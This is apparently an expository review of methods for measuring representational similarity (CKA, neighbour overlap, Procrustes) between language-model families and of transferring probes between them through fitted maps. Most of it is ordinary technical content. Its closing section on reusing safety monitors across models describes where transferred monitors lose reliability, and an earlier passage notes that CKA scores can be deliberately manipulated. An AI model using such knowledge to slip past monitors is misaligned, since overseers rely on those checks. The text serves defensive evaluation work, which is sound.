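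Davari and colleagues generated two clouds of 10,000 random points each, drawn from separate 1,000-dimensional cubes, and moved one cloud away from the other without changing the distances within either. CKA between the original and shifted points soon dropped below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. They then took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved the states for one class of images in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA fell to 0, although a single linear classifier sorted both the original and the moved states with more than 90% accuracy.

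A single distant point can also lower CKA. By a rough calculation with 1,000 prompts and a participation ratio of 100, moving one prompt's state by 10 times the typical state length lowers CKA to about 0.7, and moving it by 30 times lowers CKA to about 0.12. A low score between two families is therefore a reason to look for a few very long states before concluding that the models differ.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) addresses the same problem with a different measure, based on maps between functions on the two sets of points. CKA scores fell under shifts that kept the classes linearly separable, while the new measure stayed stable. The new measure also correctly matched the layers of separately trained networks, as CKA does.

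Davari and colleagues also showed that CKA can be changed deliberately. They retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while the CKA scores between its layers matched a chosen grid, including grids that looked like a Christmas tree and a sword. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers similar by CKA, and 85.4% after they made them all dissimilar. In the network with the raised scores, part of one class had moved far from the other images, much as in their theorem. They don't suggest that ordinary training is designed to do this, but they advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown.

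### Networks that compute the same function

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) gives an even clearer case in which activations change but the output does not. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, we can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. Its activation doubles, but the next layer receives the same input. Armenta applied this kind of rescaling to pretrained image classifiers and compared each rescaled network with its original.

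The two networks in each pair compute exactly the same function, but none of the eight similarity measures that returned a value scored them as equivalent. The rescaling stretches each axis by its own factor, and linear CKA is sensitive to such changes. CCA and PWCCA are not, so they would have passed the test, but they are of little use with short prompt lists, as we saw earlier.

This rescaling and the shifts in the previous section apply less directly to language models' hidden states, because most current models scale each hidden state to a standard size before passing it to a block. If we stretched one coordinate or moved some states a long way, this step would shrink the other coordinates, and the output would usually change. The problem is more serious for activations inside a block, where many units can be rescaled freely.

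### The same neighbours with a low CKA

Shi and colleagues point out that CKA can also fall while every prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours. Applying any increasing function to all the distances between prompts preserves their order, and therefore each prompt's nearest neighbours. But CKA depends on the distances themselves, up to a common scale, so it can be much lower.

Another example uses the same four prompts with new distances. In one model, the squared distance is 1 between prompts on the same topic and 100 between prompts on different topics. In the other, these squared distances are 99 and 100. Both models put the egg prompt closest to the butter prompt and the landlord prompt closest to the tenant prompt, and the order of all the distances is the same. But linear CKA is only 0.59, because the topic direction accounts for 99% of the variance in the first model and about a third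 in the second.

Whether these models are similar depends on what we want to do with them. A search for the closest prompt returns the same result in both, but the topic would be much easier to decode from the first model if there is a limit on the decoder's weights.

However, Shi and colleagues found that this kind of distortion explained little on real pairs of vision and language models. It could still be the reason for a low CKA, but we shouldn't assume that two models with a low score agree on the order of their distances.

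The reverse case, a high CKA with few shared neighbours, is probably more common. In the two-topic example with a CKA of 0.995, each prompt's ten nearest neighbours would all be on its own topic, but each model's ten would be an independent draw from the 499 available, so the two sets would overlap by about 2%. Identical neighbours are guaranteed only when CKA is exactly 1, because all distances then match up to scale.

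### Choosing what to report

CKA, neighbour overlap and Procrustes distance answer different questions:

| Measure | Question it answers | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Do the same large differences between prompts dominate both models? | For claims about overall geometry |
| Neighbour overlap | Are the same prompts closest to one another in both models? | For claims about individual prompts or search results |
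| Procrustes distance | How much do the states still differ after the best rotation? | When smaller components matter, or when someone plans to map one model's states to the other's by rotation |

Linear CKA with its null is a reasonable main result for a general comparison of two families. Neighbour overlap is the most useful addition because its weaknesses are very different from CKA's. Outlier dimensions can still affect neighbour overlap because they affect distances, but moving one prompt far away changes only the neighbours of that prompt and of the few prompts that had it as a neighbour.

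Procrustes distance is stricter than average decoding distance, the typical difference between the outputs of the decoders described above. Harvey and colleagues prove that if Procrustes distance is small, decoding distance is small too. The converse holds only when the difference between K and L lies in a few directions. Suppose we scale both Gram matrices to have a trace of 1 and the average squared decoding distance is 0.01. If the difference has an effective dimension of 2, the squared Procrustes distance can't exceed 0.14, but with an effective dimension of 100 it can be as high as 1.

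CKA and Procrustes distance may still agree in practice. Usama and Chang found a correlation of 0.99 between them across their comparisons, so reporting both would have added almost nothing. Procrustes distance also needs a shuffle baseline, because a rotation can closely fit even unrelated states when the models are wide and the prompts are few. Shuffling takes more computation for Procrustes distance than for CKA because each new order requires a new fit.

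Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, avoid CKA's division by studying the distance between the two centred Gram matrices instead of the cosine. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is correct on average for any number of prompts above a small minimum. They prove that no such estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. Debiased CKA averages zero over shuffles but is still biased, because dividing one unbiased estimate by others generally introduces bias.

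This distance depends on scale, which is a drawback for comparing families. If one family's hidden states are ten times as long as another's, the distance will be large even if their geometries match perfectly. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their measure is generally better than CKA, and for models with different activation scales, CKA's normalization is worth a small bias.

High CKA with low neighbour overlap suggests that the models share broad groups of prompts but not the finer distinctions within them. A within-topic shuffle can test this. Low CKA with high neighbour overlap suggests that a few long states or one large direction dominate one of the models. To check, we can remove the longest states and the largest component from both models and recompute CKA. If the score rises sharply, the original score was low more because the models weight their shared structure differently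 than because they lack it.

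## Measured similarity across model families, and whether it predicts transfer

Published CKA scores between language models from different families range from about 0.05 to nearly 0.9. Much of this spread comes from differences in prompts, layers and estimators, so a score is hard to interpret without those details. Transfer is a more direct test of what two models share, because it measures whether a probe or hidden state from one model works in the other once a fitted map converts between their hidden states.

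### Six small models on 10,000 texts

One 2026 project measured similarity and transfer on the same six models, which had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Its author was new to the field and worked alone, and the results are not peer reviewed, so they need replication. The author ran the same 10,000 texts through each model. For each pair of models, the author then computed debiased CKA between nine evenly spaced depths in one and nine in the other, which gives 81 scores.

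| Pair | Highest debiased CKA | Mean of 81 layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |

For the null, the author shuffled the texts 500 times and recomputed the highest and mean scores each time. No shuffle reached the observed values, so p is 1/501, or about 0.002. This test is easy to pass, because with 10,000 prompts even a negligible similarity is significant. The families therefore share some geometry, but the low scores mean the similarity is weak.

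The 0.914 CKA score within Llama comes from layer 0 of both models, before any layer has processed the text. The two models share a tokenizer and probably have similar token vectors, so this score reflects little more than similar inputs. The score of 0.886 between the last layers is more informative. However, Meta made both models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, so two Llama-style models trained separately might score much lower.

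Outlier dimensions may account for some of the low scores between families, particularly for the pair that includes Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose outliers are very large.

### Derived and unrelated models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REEF*, used the gap between related and unrelated models to check whether a developer had built a model on someone else's without admitting it. They ran 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, through Llama-2-7B and various other models, then computed ordinary linear CKA.

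| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Average CKA | CKA at layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Models derived from it | 0.9585 | 0.9973 |
| Unrelated models | 0.2361 | 0.2223 |

Scores stayed high even after heavy changes to the models. Llemma-7B, fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B on up to 700 billion tokens, scored 0.9962. Pruned versions with half the original width scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

CKA similarity depended more on whether models shared inherited weights than on whether they shared an architecture. OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber have the same architecture as Llama-2-7B but were trained from scratch on different data, and CKA clearly distinguished both from Llama-2-7B. It also distinguished Llama-3-8B from Llama-2-7B, although both are called Llama. A paper that reports a "within-family" score should therefore state whether the models inherited weights from each other.

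Zhang and colleagues used only 200 prompts and give no shuffle baseline for these scores. The unrelated models' scores fell below 0.2 as the number of samples grew, which suggests that part of the 0.24 between Llama and Qwen came from chance agreement. This hardly matters for detecting copies, because the gap between copies and unrelated models is so wide, but 0.24 is not a good estimate of how similar Llama is to Qwen.

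A developer might try to hide that a model was derived from another by training it to have a different geometry. Zhang and colleagues found that this ruined the model. But Davari and colleagues changed an image classifier's CKA scores with almost no loss of accuracy, so a high score is stronger evidence that one model was derived from another than a low score is that the two are independent.

### Higher scores on translated sentences

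Pythia-1.4B scored at most 0.21 with Llama-3.2-1B, another English model. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, it scored 0.84 with Tucano-1B, a Portuguese model, when each model was given the same sentences in its own language. These scores probably don't mean that Pythia resembles Tucano four times as closely as it resembles Llama.

The 0.84 is ordinary CKA, but the difference in estimators explains little of the gap. The shuffled score for that pair was b = 0.19, so the approximate correction (s − b)/(1 − b) only lowers the score s from 0.84 to 0.80. The rest of the gap must come from the models, texts, layers or treatment of tokens. The Portuguese comparison used last-layer states averaged over the whole sentence, with more weight on later tokens.

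The same study also shows how much averaging can matter. For the 36 pairs of small models mentioned earlier, the mean CKA over four datasets was 0.76 when each row was a sentence average. With the same models and texts, it fell to 0.36 when each row was one word matched with its translation, still well above the 0.03 after shuffling.

The larger comparison covered five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, each trained on one language. The ten pairs of models had an average CKA of 0.71 with the correct translations and 0.18 with shuffled ones. Each pair had only one shuffle, which is enough to estimate a baseline but can't give a p-value below 1/2 for any single pair.

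### Which scores can be compared

In 2020, Conneau and colleagues trained separate BERT models on different languages, measured the CKA between them and aligned them with a linear map. In 2023, Klabunde and colleagues compared language models on commonsense and programming prompts and found the similarity scores hard to interpret.

Two studies of fitted maps also report CKA. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares text-embedding models from five providers. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares a Transformer with RWKV, a recurrent model that reads text one token at a time.

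| Comparison | Rows | Layers | Estimator | Score | Shuffled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models, across families | 10,000 texts | Best of 81 pairs | Debiased | 0.18–0.22 | Average 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, unrelated models | 200 question samples | Layer 18 | Ordinary | 0.22 | Not given |
| *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, five research groups | Translated sentences, weighted average of tokens | Last | Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.18 |
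| *Convergence Without Understanding* | Last tokens of 800 problems | Before the "decision" layer | Ordinary | 0.875 | Not given |
| Gorbett and Jana, embedding models | Texts from several datasets | Final embedding | Ordinary | 0.60–0.88 | Not given |
| Kotama and colleagues | Single tokens | Same layer number | Ordinary | 0.05 | Not given |

No two rows use the same procedure, so readers can't use the table to rank the pairs of models by similarity. Comparing scores within a study is safer. Fang and colleagues' depth-matched curves belong in a separate category because all their models are built on Qwen.

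### Broad agreement and local disagreement

A single score for a pair of families can also hide where they agree. Wu and Khosla (2026) examined this in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, using 16 models that included Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For each model, they averaged the next-to-last layer's hidden states over each text's tokens and calculated the distances between texts. They then computed the rank correlation between the distances from each pair of models. This is representational similarity analysis rather than CKA, so the scores don't belong in the table above.

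On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts. When Wu and Khosla kept only pairs in which one text was among the other's nearest 0.5% of neighbours in either model, the correlation fell to about 0.10. With the nearest 20%, it was 0.31.

Keeping only the pairs that are close in *either* model biases the correlation downwards. This leaves out pairs that are far apart in both, so even two unrelated models would tend to get a negative correlation. But Wu and Khosla found the same pattern with a gradual weighting that multiplies a factor from each model, which doesn't create a correlation between unrelated distances. Local agreement therefore does seem to be weaker, though the figure of 0.10 may exaggerate how much weaker.

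They also tested which changes to a sentence disrupt the agreement. They gave one model the original sentences, and for the other they measured distances from the original sentences to altered versions. Changes to logical scope, such as turning "not every tenant paid" into "every tenant did not pay", reduced the agreement most. Changes to who did what to whom reduced it much less. Two models could therefore agree well by this measure even if at least one of them does not distinguish "the tenant sued the landlord" from "the landlord sued the tenant".

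### Similar states and different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* examined whether models with similar hidden states also reason alike. It covered 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems from the four benchmarks mentioned earlier. The main scores are averages over the 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

For each model, the study defined the point of decision as the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. The study concludes that models encode a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

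The large drop may not reflect reasoning. It could arise because the last layers prepare the next token and model families have different vocabularies. The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point unless the two sets of layers are quite different.

The behavioural tests used the correctness probe, trained on model A's states to predict whether A's answers were correct. It predicted whether model B's answers were correct with 66% accuracy, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). The study then removed the directions the probe relied on from a model's own states. This changed only 1.5% of answers in the first version, which was limited to the few problems that every model solved, and 5.5% in a larger version with 224 problems.

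The study concludes that models share information about correctness but don't use it. The gain from transfer is small, so it is uncertain whether they share this information at all. A correctness probe may mostly detect difficult questions. A model could lose its estimate of difficulty and still give the same answer, so the ablation provides little evidence about how the model chose that answer.

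### From a score to a map

Suppose we have a probe for model B and want to use it on model A. We run the same texts through both models, then fit a matrix M and a constant vector c so that XM + c is as close as possible to Y, where X and Y are the hidden states of A and B. An affine map allows any M, usually with a penalty on large weights, while a Procrustes map allows only a rotation or reflection. We then apply the probe to A's mapped states on texts we didn't use for fitting.

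Stitching tests whether B can use hidden states mapped from A, which is stricter than testing whether they are numerically close to B's own. We run the first layers of A, map the resulting hidden states, and run the remaining layers of B on them.

A high CKA doesn't give us the map between the two models' hidden states, because CKA is a single number and a map from a width of 2,304 to 1,536 has 3.5 million weights. If we rotated all of B's states, we would need a different map, but CKA would stay the same.

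*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* illustrates this with 36 pairs of small models. For a sentence's state in model A, the closest state in model B was the correct translation 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time after a fitted rotation. CKA was 0.713 in both cases.

Even the best rotation can fail for a particular probe when CKA is high. For the four cooking and legal prompts, it moves A's states to these positions:

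| Prompt | A after the rotation | B |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | (2, 0.71, 0.71) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Butter | (2, −0.71, −0.71) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Landlord | (−2, 0.71, 0.71) | (−2, 0, 1) |
| Tenant | (−2, −0.71, −0.71) | (−2, 0, −1) |

A probe that reads the first coordinate separates cooking from law in both columns. A probe that subtracts the third coordinate from the second gives, in B, 1 for egg and tenant and −1 for butter and landlord, but it gives 0 for every mapped prompt. As we saw, no linear decoder can read this distinction from model A.

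### Probe transfer between the small models

The six-model project tested transfer on one cross-family pair, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and on the two Llama models. For Gemma and Qwen, it used the layers with the highest CKA, 18 and 23. The author fitted linear maps on the 10,000 general texts and then tested them with three probes.

| Probe | Gemma to Qwen | Llama-3.2-1B to 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: sports or not | 0.71 | about 0.97 |
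| Toxic or harmless | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | near 0.50 | 0.67–0.75 |

Within Llama, the transferred topic probe came close to the 0.986 accuracy of a probe trained directly on the larger model. Across families, only the topic probe was clearly useful, and that result is shaky. Fitting the map on the topic texts themselves should have made the task easier, but accuracy fell to chance (0.50).

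The project also tried to transfer predictions of the next token. The mapped states of the smaller Llama model gave 58.9% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the larger model's own probe. From Gemma to Qwen, accuracy was only 4.9%, but this result probably reflects the tokenizers more than the models. The reported ceiling was 10.3%, the rate at which the two models' own predictions agreed. Yet Gemma's probe was right 66.8% of the time and Qwen's 75.3%. On the same positions with the same labels, both would be right at once, and so agree, at least 42% of the time, so the positions probably didn't match.

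The author also lists as limitations that all the models are small, that there was only one transfer pair of each kind, and that it isn't known whether the maps would work on other kinds of text. In this project, low CKA and weak transfer went together, but two pairs can't establish a general relationship.

### Moving facts between monolingual models

The rotations in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* could also move facts from one model to another. The study gave an English model the prompt "The capital of France is" and a German model the same sentence about another country. It then rotated the English model's states for "France" and used them to replace the German model's states for the country in its prompt, from a chosen layer through the last. Finally, it checked whether the German model gave a higher probability to the French capital.

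Rotated English states succeeded in the German model for 85% of the 870 pairs of countries. The German model's own states, which needed no rotation, succeeded 98% of the time, and random states with matching statistics succeeded about half the time. Across five target languages, the rotated states succeeded 66% to 85% of the time. English states without the rotation did worse than chance, although the rotation does not change CKA.

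The measure counts any rise in the probability of the new answer, so 85% doesn't mean that the German model would have named Paris in 85% of cases. The result uses the starting layer that worked best for each language. All the models in this test have the same design, so the test shows that information can pass between separately trained models, but it doesn't show that information can pass between different families.

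The best map also depended on the purpose. An affine map predicted the other model's states more accurately than a rotation did, but it found the correct translation less often (81.4% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the rotation).

### Reading one model through another's output head

Gorbett and Jana mapped the final hidden states of one model into another's output head, the matrix that turns a final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. They left the head unchanged and fitted the map on 4,000 examples. The table shows accuracy on 100 multiple-choice exam questions.

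| States from | Output head from | First model alone (%) | With the map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | 70 | 68 |
| Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-270M | 70 | 68 |
| Gemma3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 21 |

Accuracy depends mostly on the model that supplies the hidden states. Qwen scored 68% through the head of a tiny Gemma model that scored 22% on its own, so the head only has to turn a finished answer into a letter.

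Transfer also differs by direction, at 68% from Qwen to Llama and 48% from Llama to Qwen. CKA is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because the standard error with 100 questions is about five points, and another test in the same paper gives 58% from Llama to Qwen.

For longer answers, the best predictor was how often the two tokenizers produced the same token at the same position. Over 23 pairs of larger models, this rate correlated at 0.898 with text quality. The pairs that produced good text matched on at least 67% of tokens, while those that failed matched on at most 24%. The correlation therefore mainly reflects the difference between these two groups. Gemma's pairings with other families were among the failures. Even the good pairs kept only 60% to 70% of the original quality score.

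Gorbett and Jana also tried mapping states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the models, and accuracy was 0%. They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers. But they seem to have fed the mapped states directly into the output head, which expects final-layer states and would probably fail even on middle-layer states from its own model. The translation search, by contrast, worked best with rotations between middle layers.

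### Joining the layers of two models

Kotama and colleagues passed mapped states through the remaining layers. Their two models, RWKV-4-Raven-7B and Tulu-Pythia-6.9B, have different kinds of architecture but share a tokenizer, width and number of layers. Both were also trained on the same large text collection, so this was a favourable case for transfer.

Kotama and colleagues found that linear CKA between Pythia and RWKV layers with the same number averaged only 0.05, compared with 0.03 for other pairs of layers. Despite this low similarity, affine maps explained 49% of the variance in Pythia's states and 54% in RWKV's on held-out tokens. A small neural network, which they call an adapter, raised this to 56% and 58%. When they re-paired the tokens at random, the adapter always did worse than predicting the average state.

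Scaling is a likely reason for the disagreement. Kotama and colleagues computed CKA on the raw hidden states, where a few large coordinates can dominate the score, but they rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before fitting the maps. They didn't test this explanation, but computing CKA on the rescaled states would be an easy check.

The joined models could answer multiple-choice questions. One with the first 5 layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV was about as accurate as RWKV alone. But none matched Pythia, and their next-token predictions became much worse on Wikipedia text, which was outside the adapter's training data. So a map that explains half the variance can produce a working model that still loses much of the original models' ability.

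Gao's contrastive-difference study also found that transfer could be much better than expected from the similarity scores, so a low CKA is not a good reason to skip a transfer test.

### Reusing a probe or safety monitor

A probe may work on a fine-tuned version of the same model without a map. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-2-7B to separate true answers from false ones. It was about 84% accurate on that model and 81% to 82% on two fine-tuned versions, but no better than guessing on two unrelated models. We would expect that failure without a map, so it doesn't show that a mapped probe would fail too.

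To reuse a probe on a model from another family, we fit a linear map, xM + c, from the new model's hidden states x to the old model's, then apply the probe to the mapped states. If the probe's weights are w, its output is (xM + c)w = x(Mw) + cw, which is a linear probe on the new model with weights Mw. With plenty of labelled examples, we could train a probe at least as good directly on the new model, so transfer is mainly useful when labels are scarce. We should therefore compare the transferred probe with a new one trained on the few labels we have.

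Gorbett and Jana made this comparison with classifiers on text embeddings. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier built on a Mistral-family embedding model and applied to mapped states from Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Task | Map fitted on unrelated text (%) | Unrelated text plus 128 task examples (%) | New classifier from 128 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 65.6 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
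| Whether one sentence implies another | 58.8 | 72.9 | 61.8 |
| Encyclopedia category | 79.6 | 96.5 | 93.2 |
| News topic | 71.4 | 88.2 | 86.5 |

Transfer did worse than the new classifier on all four tasks when the map was fitted only on unrelated text. Adding 128 task examples to that text made transfer better on all four, by 2 to 11 percentage points. We should therefore fit the map partly on text like the monitor's real inputs, even if we can't label it.

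Before relying on a transferred monitor, we should also test:

- **False alarms at the chosen threshold.** Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. If transfer raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, accuracy falls only from 99% to 95%, but false alarms rise from about 1,000 to 5,000.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** In one of Gorbett and Jana's tests, accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 94.4% after mapping, but the AUC for spotting texts from outside the task fell from 0.954 to 0.802. A monitor could look almost unchanged on familiar prompts and be much less reliable on new ones.
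- **Small changes that matter.** The test set should include pairs such as "the tenant threatened the landlord" and "the landlord threatened the tenant". Similarity between families may depend very little on this distinction.
- **The new model's own behaviour.** Whether a text is toxic doesn't depend on which model reads it, so old labels still apply. Whether a model is about to give a false answer does depend on the model, so we need labels from the new one.
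- **A map fitted on shuffled pairs.** If it works as well as the real map, the monitor's apparent success doesn't come from a correspondence between the models.

CKA can still help us choose which layers to try first, as long as we choose them using different texts from those in the final test.
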